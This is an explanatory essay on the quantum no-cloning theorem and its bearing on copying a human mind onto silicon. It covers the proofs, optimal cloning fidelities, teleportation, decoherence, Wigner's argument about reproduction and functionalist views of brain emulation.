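# Copying a Conscious Mind: The No-Cloning Theorem, Personal Identity and Silicon

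## Three questions about copying a mind

The no-cloning theorem is a result in quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles. It rules out any physical process that would turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that same state. Engineers rely on it in cryptography, because an eavesdropper who cannot copy a quantum signal has to disturb it to learn anything. Physicists, philosophers and enthusiasts of "uploading" (moving a person's mind onto a computer) have also asked whether the theorem makes a human mind impossible to copy.

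This case shows where they disagree. On Monday a team scans a living woman's brain without harming her, and she goes home. On Tuesday, while she eats breakfast, the team switches on a silicon computer that runs a copy of her mind. The copy talks like her and remembers her childhood. Its last memory before Tuesday morning is of lying in the scanner, because the scan came before her journey home.

The first question is whether anyone can make such a copy. The obstacle could be physics, if a law of nature rules it out, or engineering, if the job is too hard for any instrument people will ever build. The second question is whether the copy would be her. Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two new coins can match in every detail and still be two coins. The third question is whether the copy would be conscious, meaning whether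 it would feel like anything to be that machine when it says it would like some coffee.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think that the copy has real feelings but is a new person with the woman's memories. Someone else may expect the machine to match her in every conversation but feel nothing. The no-cloning theorem is about making copies, so by itself it does not settle the questions of identity or consciousness.

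It matters that the woman survives. In the usual science-fiction story, a machine scans a traveller, destroys her and rebuilds her on another planet. Only one person is left at the end, so it is easy to say that she travelled. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks why, if the original stays alive, you would be sure of waking up as the copy on Mars when you might equally find yourself still on Earth. He also describes a climber who copies herself as a backup before a dangerous trip, comes home unhurt and finds the copy an expensive nuisance. Is destroying the copy murder, suicide or neither?

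Writers on the subject often treat these questions as one. Aaronson sees no test that could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second instance of you, so he doubts that anyone could justify calling only one of them real. Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, assumes that exactly duplicating the physical state behind a person's experience would bring back the same experience of the same person. He replies to readers who reject this assumption that the puzzles about duplication then disappear anyway. That conclusion seems hasty, because even if the copy is a new person, the team has still made something that will insist, with apparent sincerity, that it owns the woman's house.

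### Behavioural, molecular and quantum copies

The word "copy" can also mean several things, and most of the confusion about the theorem starts here.

A behavioural copy responds to every situation as the woman would, but need not resemble her brain in any other way. Aaronson's extreme example, in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, is a table that lists a person's answer to every question anyone could ask within a million years. The table would be absurdly large but finite, so some computer could in principle hold it.

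A molecular copy of a brain has the same kinds of molecules in the same places, to whatever precision matters for the chemistry. A silicon machine cannot be such a copy, because chips do not contain the molecules of a brain, but it could store a record of every molecule and calculate what they would all do next.

A quantum copy matches the exact quantum state of the original, down to the last electron.

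The no-cloning theorem directly restricts only quantum copies. People can still record what the woman says and does, and repeat it. In principle, they can also list the kind of each molecule and its position to some fixed precision, and copy the list a thousand times. Whether any instrument could collect that list from a living brain is an engineering question. Aaronson (2016), in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, says that nobody knows how finely one would have to simulate a brain to duplicate someone's subjective identity, and that the theorem would be an obstacle if the simulation had to reach the molecular level. That is right only if "molecular" includes the quantum state of each molecule, not just its kind and position.

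The theorem could still matter indirectly. Suppose tiny quantum details in the woman's brain sometimes determine which choice she makes. A copy without those details would sooner or later act differently from how she would have acted, so the limit on copying quantum states would also limit how well a copy could reproduce her behaviour. Whether this is the case depends on how brains work, which we can't learn from the theorem.

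Biologists use "clone" for something much weaker than any of these, an animal with the same DNA as another. ScienceAlert gives the example of Dolly the sheep, who died at six, about half a sheep's usual lifespan, while four clones from her cell line were healthy at nine. A clone in the physicist's sense would have to reproduce the positions, movements and energy levels of all the original's particles, along with every bond between them. A biological clone of the woman would be a baby with her genes and none of her memories, so it would not even be a behavioural copy.

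### The physics in plain words

Classical information is information held in clearly distinguishable states, which people can read and copy without disturbing them. The marks on a faxed page are an example. In his 2016 talk, Aaronson recalls that at about five he believed his father's fax machine sent the paper itself down the wire, until he understood that it sent only a pattern that anyone could copy.

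Light comes in small units called photons, and each photon has a polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. A quantum state is the complete quantum-mechanical description of a physical system, and it determines the probabilities of all measurement results. For example, when a photon glances off a wet road, the quantum state of its polarisation gives the chance that it will pass through a polarising sunglasses lens. That chance is small because glare from a road is mostly horizontally polarised and the lens passes vertically polarised light.

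A qubit is the simplest quantum system. Its state can be any weighted combination, or superposition, of two basic states, 0 and 1. Physicists write this as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are the weights. The polarisation of a photon is a qubit, with vertical as 0 and horizontal as 1. A photon polarised at 45 degrees has equal weights. Polarised sunglasses tilted 45 degrees the right way let through every such photon, but on average only half of vertical or horizontal ones, so the photon can't be secretly vertical or horizontal.

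The lens measures the photon's polarisation. With the sunglasses upright, the 45-degree photon passes with probability |α|², which is one half, and if it passes it comes out vertical. Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, stresses that a polariser gives only one of two results, "along" or "against", and that the measurement overwrites the original polarisation. The weights can take a continuous range of values, so someone who receives a single photon in an unknown state cannot work them out from this one result and prepare a second photon to match.

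Quantum systems are entangled when their joint state can't be described by giving each system a state of its own. Their correlations resemble those between two balls, one black and one white, that two friends draw from a bag without looking. Whoever looks first knows which ball the other has. The comparison doesn't hold in every case, as Penrose (1989) shows in *The Emperor's New Mind* with an example from the physicist David Mermin. Two entangled particles fly apart to two detectors, each of which has three settings and gives a result of yes or no. Quantum theory predicts that the results are always opposite when the settings match, and opposite exactly half of the time when the settings are chosen at random.

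Now suppose that each particle carried its answers from the start, as the balls carry their colours. To give opposite answers on every matching setting, the particles would need opposite lists, such as yes-yes-no and no-no-yes. Across the nine pairs of settings, these lists disagree in five cases and agree in four. The lists yes-yes-yes and no-no-no disagree in all nine. No pair of opposite lists brings the disagreement down to half. Alain Aspect and his colleagues in Paris ran such experiments on pairs of photons, and the results fitted quantum theory. So if something in the woman's brain were entangled with something outside it, a scan of her brain alone would miss part of the state.

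A substrate is the physical material that carries a mind or a computation, such as neurons or silicon chips. Penrose's example is the text he was typing. It existed as glowing letters on a screen, then as small displacements of electric charge, then as magnetic patterns on a disk, and the next day he could call it back to the screen with nothing lost. His opponents thought a person could change substrate in the same way.

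### Where the question came from

The idea that quantum physics might prevent anyone from fully inspecting a living thing is older than the no-cloning theorem. In a 1932 lecture that Aaronson quotes, the physicist Niels Bohr said that anyone who tried to trace what single atoms do in an animal's vital functions would doubtless kill the animal.

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, connected this kind of limit with duplicated people. In his 1989 book, a traveller steps into a machine that records every atom and electron of his body and sends the information to Venus, where he is reassembled. The staff are supposed to destroy the original, but the drug they gave him wears off too early. They tell him that his real self has arrived safely and that they can now painlessly dispose of the redundant copy. Penrose asked whether the traveller's awareness would be in two places, and wondered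 whether copying might inevitably destroy the original, making it impossible in principle to keep two viable copies. At that point in the book, he took the puzzle only as a hint that quantum mechanics matters to understanding mental phenomena.

Four years later, *Teleporting an unknown quantum state* (1993), by Bennett and colleagues, described a process of this kind in theory, for quantum states rather than people. A sender splits the information in an unknown state into a classical part and a non-classical part, and a receiver who gets both can make an accurate replica. The process destroys the original state, as the no-cloning theorem requires. Bennett and colleagues took the name "teleportation" from science fiction. The Quantum Atlas' *Quantum Teleportation* compares the process to a text message containing the full quantum description of an object, whose matter stays behind. When a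 journalist asked Asher Peres, one of the inventors, whether teleporting a human being would send the soul as well or only the body, he answered that it would send only the soul. By "soul" he meant the quantum state, as Vedral explains in *Only the soul gets teleported*. Teleportation would not help the team in the Monday and Tuesday case, because sending the woman's whole quantum state elsewhere would leave nobody with that state behind.

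On 25 March 1997, Porter applied the no-cloning theorem to uploading on the Extropians' mailing list, a 1990s forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing and death through technology. In *Quantum uploads and fast minds* (1997), he asked what would follow for uploading if mental states were quantum states in the brain, as Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed. He cited the "No-Clone Theorem" and noted that it concerns *arbitrary* states, so machines could still copy particular known states, or copy any state with limited errors. He concluded that uploading and copying were "all still possible". He also hoped that some gentle form of measurement might read a quantum state into a classical blueprint and leave the original intact. This is impossible for an unknown state, because anyone with the complete blueprint could build as many duplicates as they liked, which the theorem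 rules out.

Others on the list thought the worry was misplaced. A September post by YakWaxx (1997) quotes list member John K. Clark, who argued that if a change as small as a quantum jump made him a new person, he would die every time he had a cup of coffee, since coffee changes him far more. YakWaxx answered that consciousness was what had to be preserved, whatever happened to the physical state. A 1998 post titled *Re: more teleportation* passes on a similar argument, that magnetic resonance scans scramble the quantum states of large numbers of atomic nuclei without affecting patients' appetites. This is decent evidence that those states do not matter to who the patient is, but weaker evidence about the states the scanner leaves alone.

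The question reached a much larger audience in 2016. In March the YouTuber CGP Grey published a video asking whether the transporter in *Star Trek* kills its passengers and replaces them with copies. Henry Reich, who makes the MinutePhysics videos, replied with the no-cloning theorem. Gizmodo's *There's No Cloning in Quantum Mechanics* reproduces his argument that "if the quantum states of some electrons somewhere in the brain are critical" to determining who you are, then a transporter must obey the rules of quantum teleportation, and whatever it leaves behind is not you. Within weeks Gidney rejected as invalid the general argument that no-cloning makes brains impossible to copy, even granting that identity depends on quantum states, because a brain that uses its quantum information to guide behaviour gradually reveals that information. Reich's December video on the theorem, minutephysics'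 *The No Cloning Theorem* (2016), has had more than two million views.

### Four views

The disagreement has since settled into four main positions. The first is that a mind is a pattern of activity that people could in principle copy onto silicon, as they copy a text from paper to disk. The second is more cautious, and Aaronson explores it without claiming it is true: brains may hold quantum details that affect what people do and that no one can copy. The third is that conscious experience is itself a quantum state, so the woman's experience on Monday could no more be duplicated than any other unknown state. The fourth is that consciousness needs living tissue or some particular physical structure, in which case the machine that the team switches on during her breakfast could run a flawless program and still feel nothing.

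## What the no-cloning theorem forbids and what it allows

People who hold these four views disagree about minds and brains, but they all accept the no-cloning theorem, which can be proved in a few lines from the basic rules of quantum mechanics. In *Quantum cloning*, Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues trace the theorem to 1982, when the physicist Nick Herbert published a scheme for sending messages faster than light. The scheme needed a machine that could copy single photons. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, replied that no such machine is possible.

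### What a copier does to a superposition

A copying machine for qubits would take in two of them. One is in the state that somebody wants to copy. The other is a blank, like a clean sheet in a photocopier, and always starts in the same state. Suppose the machine copies 0 and 1 correctly:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Now someone feeds it the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, which for a photon is a polarisation of 45 degrees. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a process acts on each part of a superposition separately and the results add up. So the machine has to produce

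(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two true copies would be the superposition multiplied by itself:

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

The machine has made an entangled pair, which is a different state from two true copies. If someone measures whether each photon is vertical or horizontal, the entangled photons always agree, while two true copies would disagree half the time.

Fidelity is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close a copied quantum state is to the original. Here it equals the chance that the machine's output passes a test that true copies always pass. For two photons at 45 degrees, the test is to send both through polarized sunglasses tilted at 45 degrees. Multiplying the weights of the matching terms, adding the products and squaring the total gives the chance: (1/√2 × 1/2 + 1/√2 × 1/2)² = 1/2. Both photons get through half of the time, and neither does the other half.

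Copying also disturbs the original. Bužek and Hillery, in *Quantum copying*, worked out what happens if the machine keeps an internal record of which basic state it copied. Both photons then still give the right odds when measured as vertical or horizontal, but they give random results when measured diagonally, whatever the original would have done before copying. Georgiev (2013), in *Quantum No-Go Theorems and Consciousness*, calls the output of such a machine a pseudo-copy, because measuring the original corrupts the copy too.

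### What a copier does to two overlapping states

The second proof starts from the overlap of two states, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. For two linearly polarised photons, it is the cosine of the angle between their polarisations. The overlap is 0 for vertical and horizontal polarisations, and about 0.71 for vertical and 45-degree polarisations, which no measurement on a single photon can reliably tell apart.

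Any process in an isolated system leaves the overlap of two states unchanged, a property that physicists call unitarity. Jennings and Leifer (2015), in *No Return to Classical Reality*, apply it to a machine that is supposed to copy two different states with overlap *s*. Before copying, each state sits beside an identical blank, so the overlap of the two arrangements is *s* × 1 = *s*. After copying, there are two of each, and the overlap is *s* × *s*. Because the process can't change the overlap,

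*s* = *s*²

and the only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1. A machine that copied both vertical and 45-degree photons would have to bring their overlap down from 0.71 to 0.5, which would make them easier to tell apart than they were to begin with. An internal record in the machine doesn't help, since it only multiplies the right-hand side by another number no greater than 1.

The linearity argument shows that no machine can copy every state. The overlap argument also rules out a machine that copies just two different states, if those states overlap at all.

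It also shows what is still possible. If *s* = 1, there is only one state to copy, and anyone who knows what it is can prepare it again. For example, someone who knows that a photon is vertical can make a million vertical photons. If *s* = 0, the states are mutually distinguishable, and one machine can copy either of them perfectly without anyone knowing which one went in. Wootters and Zurek (2025) point out in *The no-cloning theorem* that each such machine works for only one set of distinguishable states. A copier for vertical and horizontal photons fails on diagonal ones, and vice versa, so someone who holds a photon in a completely unknown state doesn't know which machine to use.

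Better technology would not get round this. Suppose Alice and Bob share an entangled pair of photons. To signal 0 or 1, Alice measures hers either upright or diagonally. Bob's photon takes on a matching polarisation, but he can't read it because he doesn't know which way to hold his lens. If he could make a thousand copies, he could try both ways and learn Alice's message at once, however far away she was. This was Herbert's scheme, and it would have worked with a working cloner.

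### How good an imperfect copy can be

The theorem rules out only perfect copies. The simplest way to make imperfect ones is to measure the qubit and prepare two new qubits to match the result. Every qubit state corresponds to a direction in ordinary space. If that direction makes an angle θ with a randomly chosen measurement axis, the result is "along" with probability (1 + cos θ)/2 and "against" with probability (1 − cos θ)/2. Each new qubit's fidelity to the original equals the probability of the result it was prepared to match, so the average fidelity is the sum of the squares of the two probabilities, (1 + cos² θ)/2. Averaged over all directions, cos² θ is 1/3, so the fidelity is 2/3.

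Bužek and Hillery found a better method in 1996. Their machine spreads the original's information over two output qubits and a third that belongs to the machine, without measuring the state. Both outputs have a fidelity of 5/6 for every possible input. Later work, including *Optimal universal quantum cloning and state estimation*, proved that no universal copier can do better. Scarani and colleagues describe how Nicolas Gisin reached the same limit another way in 1998, by showing that a copier with a fidelity above 5/6 would again allow signals faster than light.

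The 5/6 fidelity applies to both outputs, so the "original" is damaged as much as the copy. Other machines damage the original less and the copy more. If the original must come through undamaged, the copy's fidelity can't exceed 1/2, the average for a qubit in a random state.

Suppose someone copies 100 independent qubits one by one with the best machine. On average, about 83 will pass the test. The chance that all 100 pass is (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 100 million. If they measured and re-prepared each qubit instead, the chance would be (2/3)^100, which is less than 1 in 100 million billion.

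Copying the qubits one by one is not the best way to get the whole set right. For a system with *d* distinguishable states, Scarani and colleagues give the best fidelity of each copy as (*d* + 3)/(2(*d* + 1)). A set of 100 qubits has 2^100 distinguishable states, so the best fidelity is barely above 1/2, compared with 1 in 100 million for copying one by one. Tossing a coin to decide whether the original becomes copy A or copy B, and putting a random state in the other place, achieves almost the same fidelity, but nobody would accept that as a way of backing up a person.

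Copying is much more accurate when there are many specimens in the same state. The best possible copier can turn 100 photons with the same unknown polarisation into 200 with a fidelity of about 0.995. This is why telephone companies can amplify the pulses in optical fibres, which contain around 100 photons even after a long journey. There is, however, only one specimen of a brain's quantum state.

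How much it matters to copy the exact quantum state depends on what the copy is for. The exact quantum states of two pages from the same printer would have a fidelity of practically zero, but both pages are readable.

### Teleportation step by step

Although an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, it can be moved, and the 1993 protocol of Bennett and colleagues does this perfectly. Alice has a qubit in an unknown state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and wants Bob to have a qubit in that state.

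Before anything else happens, the two of them share a pair of entangled qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Alice keeps one and Bob takes the other away with him. Alice then has two qubits, the unknown one and her half of the pair. She measures them jointly, which means that she asks how they are related without asking what either of them is. There are four possible results, each with probability 1/4 whatever α and β are, so the result tells her nothing about the unknown state. Depending on the result, Bob's qubit is now in one of these states:

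α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

α|0⟩ − β|1⟩

α|1⟩ + β|0⟩

α|1⟩ − β|0⟩

Bob can't tell which, and without more information his qubit looks completely random to him. Alice sends him her result, which takes two ordinary bits and can be done by telephone. Depending on the result, he leaves his qubit alone, flips the sign, swaps 0 and 1, or does both of these. The operations are the same whatever α and β are, so he doesn't need to know their values. His qubit is then in exactly the state Alice's was in.

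Alice's two qubits end up in one of four standard entangled states, none of which contains α or β, so the original is destroyed. It has to be, because if Alice still had her qubit in its old state after Bob recovered it, the two of them would have cloned it. Alice must also learn nothing about α and β, since any measurement that revealed something about them would have damaged the state Bob received. Aaronson uses the original's destruction in his own account of personal identity.

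### Coins with unknown odds

Something like the no-cloning theorem holds without quantum mechanics. In the discussion below Baez's *Cloning in Classical Mechanics* (2023), Dan Piponi gives the example of a closed box holding a coin that is heads with an unknown probability *p*. Your task is to produce two boxes, each holding a coin that is heads with probability *p*, independently of the other.

You can open the box and set the coins in both new boxes to match the one you see. Each new box then has the right odds, but the two coins always match, whereas independent coins would sometimes differ. No other rule works either, because a rule can only react to heads or tails. The chance of ending up with two heads is therefore *p* times one fixed number plus (1 − *p*) times another, which is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Independent copies need *p*², which is a curve. The quantum proof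 from linearity relies on the same conflict, since copying would require a linear process to produce a square.

The overlap proof also applies to classical probability distributions. Jennings and Leifer show that the ordinary laws of motion can't change how much two distributions overlap, so no classical machine can copy two distributions that overlap but differ. They conclude that no-cloning is not unique to quantum physics. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, reach the same conclusion and add a classical version of teleportation. In their example, Charlie starts with odds for his own coin. After Alice shuffles hers, those odds no longer apply to it, and they come to apply to a coin in Bob's box.

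The classical result is much weaker in practice. The coin under the lid is already heads or tails, and that fact is easy to copy. Only the odds can't be copied, and they often matter less than how the coin landed. A qubit has no such underlying fact, at least not in any simple form, as Mermin's example of the two detectors showed.

Physicists disagree about what the unknown quantum state is. Fuchs and Stacey defend QBism, the view that a quantum state is a set of somebody's expectations and not a thing in the world. If so, the woman's brain doesn't contain an uncopyable object, though it would still be impossible to build a second brain that justified exactly the same expectations. Jennings and Leifer take the opposite side, citing Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph's theorem that, under certain assumptions, the quantum state is an objective property of the system. The limit on copying is the same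 on both views, so the no-cloning theorem can't settle which is right.

### Why a camera works

Decoherence, the rapid loss of a system's quantum superpositions as it interacts with its surroundings, explains why people can take photographs even though quantum states are so hard to copy.

When sunlight hits a book on a table, the photons bounce off in directions that depend on where the book is, so each carries away a little information about its position. The light acts as a copier of the kind in the proof from linearity, with "here" and "there" in place of 0 and 1. If the book were in a superposition of two places, the light would turn it into a huge entangled state with two parts, one in which the book is here and the photons carry the information "here", and one in which the book is there and they carry the information "there". Anyone who looked would find the book in one place or the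 other. Detecting the superposition would require measuring the book and practically all of the light together, which nobody can do.

Zurek calls this process quantum Darwinism. Some states of an object, which he calls pointer states, survive contact with the environment and leave many records, or "offspring," in it. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) is his account of how this produces an objective world. Many people can find out where the book is without disturbing it because each of them intercepts a different part of the light. *Decoherence challenges in Nanoscience* (2025) describes the signature of the effect, which is that a reasonably large fragment of the environment contains almost all the information about the pointer states that the whole environment has. Collecting more of the light therefore reveals little more about where the book is.

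The records can keep some quantum correlations that prevent a perfect reading from any one fragment, and *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery* (2026) is part of the continuing work on how an observer recovers the information. Whatever the details, the environment copies one set of mutually distinguishable alternatives, which the no-cloning theorem allows. Every visible property of an object, including the shape of a neuron, has already been copied this way, though physicists still argue about how fast decoherence destroys the more delicate states inside a neuron.

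### Silicon, DNA, synapses and quantum memories

It is now fairly easy to say where the theorem makes a difference.

A digital memory chip stores a bit as the presence or absence of an electric charge. These two conditions are distinguishable, and the circuit restores weakened charges whenever it refreshes the memory, so small errors don't build up. The weights of a trained neural network, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another, are long strings of such bits. Anyone with the file can make a thousand copies and check that each is identical. If the network uses random numbers to choose its words, the software usually calculates them from a starting number that can also be copied. The theorem does forbid copying the chip's exact quantum state, but such a copy would be of no use because the chip is designed so that its computation doesn't depend on the exact state.

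A digital machine is easier to copy than a classical machine made of smoothly moving parts. Baez reports a proof by Aaron Fenyes that a device for cloning the exact state of a classical mechanical system must be, roughly, at least as complex as the system. Computers avoid this problem because they only need to distinguish a fixed set of alternatives.

DNA is a molecule and so obeys quantum mechanics, but Scarani and colleagues explain that its message lies in which molecules are present (adenine, thymine, cytosine or guanine), not in their quantum states. Nobody finds a superposition of "being adenine" and "being thymine", so the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent a cell from copying its genes or a laboratory from reading them. Scarani and colleagues leave open whether nature processes this information entirely classically.

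The strength of a synapse, the junction through which neurons pass signals, can vary by degrees and depends on things like its size and the number of receptor molecules on the receiving side. These are still facts about which molecules are where, so the theorem doesn't prevent copying them. A synapse also behaves like Piponi's coin, since an incoming signal triggers a release of neurotransmitter only some of the time, and you learn little about the odds by watching it once. But unlike the coin in the box, the same synapse will act again, and its odds come from physical machinery that one could in principle examine and rebuild. The theorem would matter only if a synapse's contribution to the mind depended on the quantum states of its molecules.

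The theorem applies to the memory of a quantum computer. Its qubits are in superpositions and entangled with each other, so an operator who doesn't know their state can't back them up in the middle of a calculation. Engineers protect the information by spreading each qubit over many physical ones, which lets them detect errors without revealing the qubit's state. Because the theorem only forbids copying unknown states, someone who has the program can still run it again from the beginning and prepare a second memory in the same state, as long as the program includes no measurements with random results. So a mind running on a quantum computer might be repeatable from the start even if no one could copy it halfway through a thought.

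### Wigner's argument that life should not reproduce

Living things were copying themselves long before anyone proved the theorem, and in 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner thought that quantum mechanics made this astonishing. He treated an organism as a quantum state ν and its food as another state *w*, and asked how often the laws of motion would turn one organism plus food into two organisms plus some remainder *r*:

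ν ⊗ *w* → ν ⊗ ν ⊗ *r*

The sign ⊗ means "together with". Wigner assumed that the law governing such a complicated system was effectively random, much as John von Neumann had when he derived the second law of thermodynamics. An organism is such a special arrangement of matter that only a vanishingly small fraction of random laws would turn one into two of the same kind. Wigner wrote that reproduction "appears to be a miracle" to a physicist.

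Wigner came close to finding the no-cloning theorem, but he was asking how many laws would copy some state and did not think to ask whether any law could copy every state. Fuchs and Stacey note that he even said a superposition of states that can reproduce should be able to reproduce too, which linearity makes impossible.

Wigner found the argument "not truly conclusive", according to *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009). He and the physicist Peter Landsberg, whose estimate was slightly less pessimistic, wrote in a letter reprinted as *Reply to Professor Ageno's Letter* (1997) that they hoped to include more features of living matter in the calculation.

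Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, supplied some of them. A strand of DNA acts as a template for a complementary strand, which then acts as a template for a strand like the first, as a photographer makes a negative and prints from it. Wigner's estimate might be right for a molecule that copies itself directly, but DNA copies itself in two steps, each of which is ordinary chemistry with a probability close to 1. Fong added that the offspring need not be exact copies. A gene can undergo many changes without visible effect on the organism, so there are far more acceptable outcomes than Wigner's equation allows.

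*Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) raises what seems to me the decisive objection to Wigner's reasoning. His reasoning would rule out every specialised construction, including the building of cars in a factory. The design of whatever gets built can be in a recipe, such as DNA, and need not be in the laws of nature, as Wigner assumed. General-purpose laws can then carry out the recipe in small steps, none of which is specific to rabbits. Marletto also distinguishes reproducing a property from cloning a state. A vast number of different quantum states count as "being a bacterium", and a bacterium only has to produce another state from this set.

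*Quantum mechanical Universal constructor* contains a proof that no machine with finite resources could build every possible quantum system, including itself, though a machine that did so approximately might exist. Marletto replies that the proof requires the machine to copy every state exactly, which the no-cloning theorem forbids, but that living things make only a few kinds of product and don't need to reproduce the exact state of any of them.

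This is mostly encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain, as it suggests that a copy could be good enough without being exact at the quantum level. But Marletto's argument also implies that some ways of copying have limited accuracy. If a scanner recorded a bacterium point by point and a printer rebuilt it from raw materials, nothing in the process would distinguish a feature of the bacterium from a mistake, which would limit its accuracy. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the conclusion that accurate reproduction can't work by copying the whole organism in this way. Cells reproduce accurately because they copy a digital recipe and build the rest from scratch. There is no known recipe for the woman's memories, which she acquired rather than inherited. A team that scanned her brain would have to use its own knowledge of what neurons and synapses normally look like to decide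 which oddities in the data were errors and which were hers.

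## The view that a mind is a pattern that can be copied onto silicon

Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Pain, for example, is a state that typically follows injury, makes the sufferer want it to stop, and leads to wincing and complaint. On this view, a team copying a brain must keep every feature that affects such roles and can discard the rest.

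If a mind is a pattern, the same mental state could occur in very different materials, a thesis philosophers call multiple realisability. Pain is the usual example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Multiple Realizability* explains. An octopus brain is built very differently from a human one, yet many biologists think an octopus can feel pain.

Functionalists think a system's inner organisation matters as well as its behaviour. Aaronson's giant table of answers would reply to every question as the woman would, but it has no inner states that act on one another as hers do. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the number of states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. The list leaves out what the components are made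 of. If a silicon machine fits the same list as the woman's brain and is in the corresponding state, Chalmers calls it her functional isomorph. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin may have the same organisation as a waking one but not share her experiences.

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which says that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences, as long as that organisation is described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave. He treats this as a law of nature and leaves open whether experience is anything more than the organisation.

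If he is right, and if the components that matter are things like neurons, the no-cloning theorem does not rule out copying the mind. A list of distinguishable states and rules is classical information, so the team can copy it any number of times.

Philosophers disagree about this view. Only about a third of respondents to a large 2020 survey of philosophers accepted functionalism, as Saad notes in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. More people accept the weaker claim that a computer could in principle have experiences, and most of the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) favoured it.

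Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked out what the functionalist picture would require in practice. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces only some of a system's properties, from an emulation, which also reproduces the way its parts cause one another to change. To emulate a brain, a team would need a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but would not have to understand how the brain produces intelligence, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop behind their report, has long urged people to preserve brains after death because he believes the fine structure holds a person's memories and character.

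According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the claim that an emulation could do the woman's job and fool her friends requires no strong assumption about the nature of minds, but the further claim that it would have experiences like hers depends on multiple realisability.

### The argument from tolerance

A living brain constantly disturbs its own quantum state. At body temperature, molecules collide with random energies of around 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and each collision changes the state. Synapses replace most of their proteins within weeks. Magnetic resonance scans scramble the quantum state further, a general anaesthetic alters the activity of the whole brain for hours, and a mild concussion jolts the whole brain at once. The fidelity between the quantum state of the woman's brain now and its state a second ago is practically zero, yet she keeps her memories and character.

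Sandberg and Bostrom add the more extreme case of some people who nearly drowned in cold water. They became so cold that their brain activity stopped for a time, yet they recovered as the people they had been. So long-term memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. The team might lose what the woman was thinking during the scan and other very recent memories, but not her memories of childhood.

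Functionalists conclude that the mind cannot consist in the brain's exact quantum state, because that state changes drastically while the mind persists. They think it must consist in features that survive, such as which neurons connect to which, how strong the synapses are, and which channels sit in which membranes. Each of these features involves so many molecules that a single collision makes no difference to it. The environment also already copies features of this kind. A silicon copy would not have the woman's original quantum state, but her own brain would not have it a moment later either.

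Chalmers uses the same facts to argue against his opponents. If experience depended on the fine details of the material as well as on its organisation, the constant changes in those details might be altering everyone's experiences from moment to moment without anyone noticing. Few people would accept this, and Chalmers sees no principled reason why rearranging molecules should leave experience unchanged while replacing neurons with silicon would alter it.

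The argument works only if there is some level of detail below which the team can ignore what the brain is doing. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Engineers can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom, and programmers can ignore the currents inside a chip. But in a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, and nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation won't work if brains are like this at every scale.

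*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) ranks levels of detail for simulating a brain from 1, a program that handles thoughts as whole units, to 11, which includes quantum interactions within and between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the report, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. A level 4 model includes each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses. A level 6 model also includes the electrical state of the cell's membranes and the concentrations of chemicals in each of its compartments.

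A digital machine can represent smoothly varying quantities only to a limited precision, but noise in the brain limits how much precision could matter. Electrical recordings from brain tissue typically show fluctuations of around a millivolt when neurons fire, over background noise of some tens of microvolts. Even if the noise were only ten microvolts, a millivolt would contain about 100 distinguishable levels, and seven bits can represent 128.

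Small errors in the copy could still grow. Stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, and a circuit of just three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences become large. The copy would therefore soon stop matching the woman step for step. But if someone could run her Monday evening twice with different heat noise, the two evenings would not match either. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's natural noise. The copy would then behave in one of the ways she might have. A good random number generator would be enough to supply the randomness, unless the brain's noise contains hidden variables that matter.

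### From a disturbed brain to a rebuilt one

The argument from tolerance is strong evidence that no exact quantum state is essential to a mind, but weaker evidence that a separate reconstruction would capture everything essential to that mind.

A reader makes the argument most briefly in *[link] Scott Aaronson on free will*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong: "I'm not a perfect copy of myself from one moment to the next". Another reader objected that nobody is a copy of their earlier self, perfect or not, because a copy is a second thing. The objection is partly about whether the copy would be the same person, but it also bears on what the copy would contain. In every case where a mind survived a disturbance, the original brain was there before and after. Whatever the disturbance left alone could have preserved the mind, including things that nobody listed as necessary to copy.

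Consciousness disappears under anaesthesia and comes back afterwards, so something that can bring it back must last through the operation. Functionalists think this is the wiring and the synapses. But the patient's neurons also stay alive throughout, with working membranes and metabolism, as do those of someone who recovers from a cold-water accident. These cases can't show which of the surviving features makes the return of consciousness possible, because nobody has taken all the others away.

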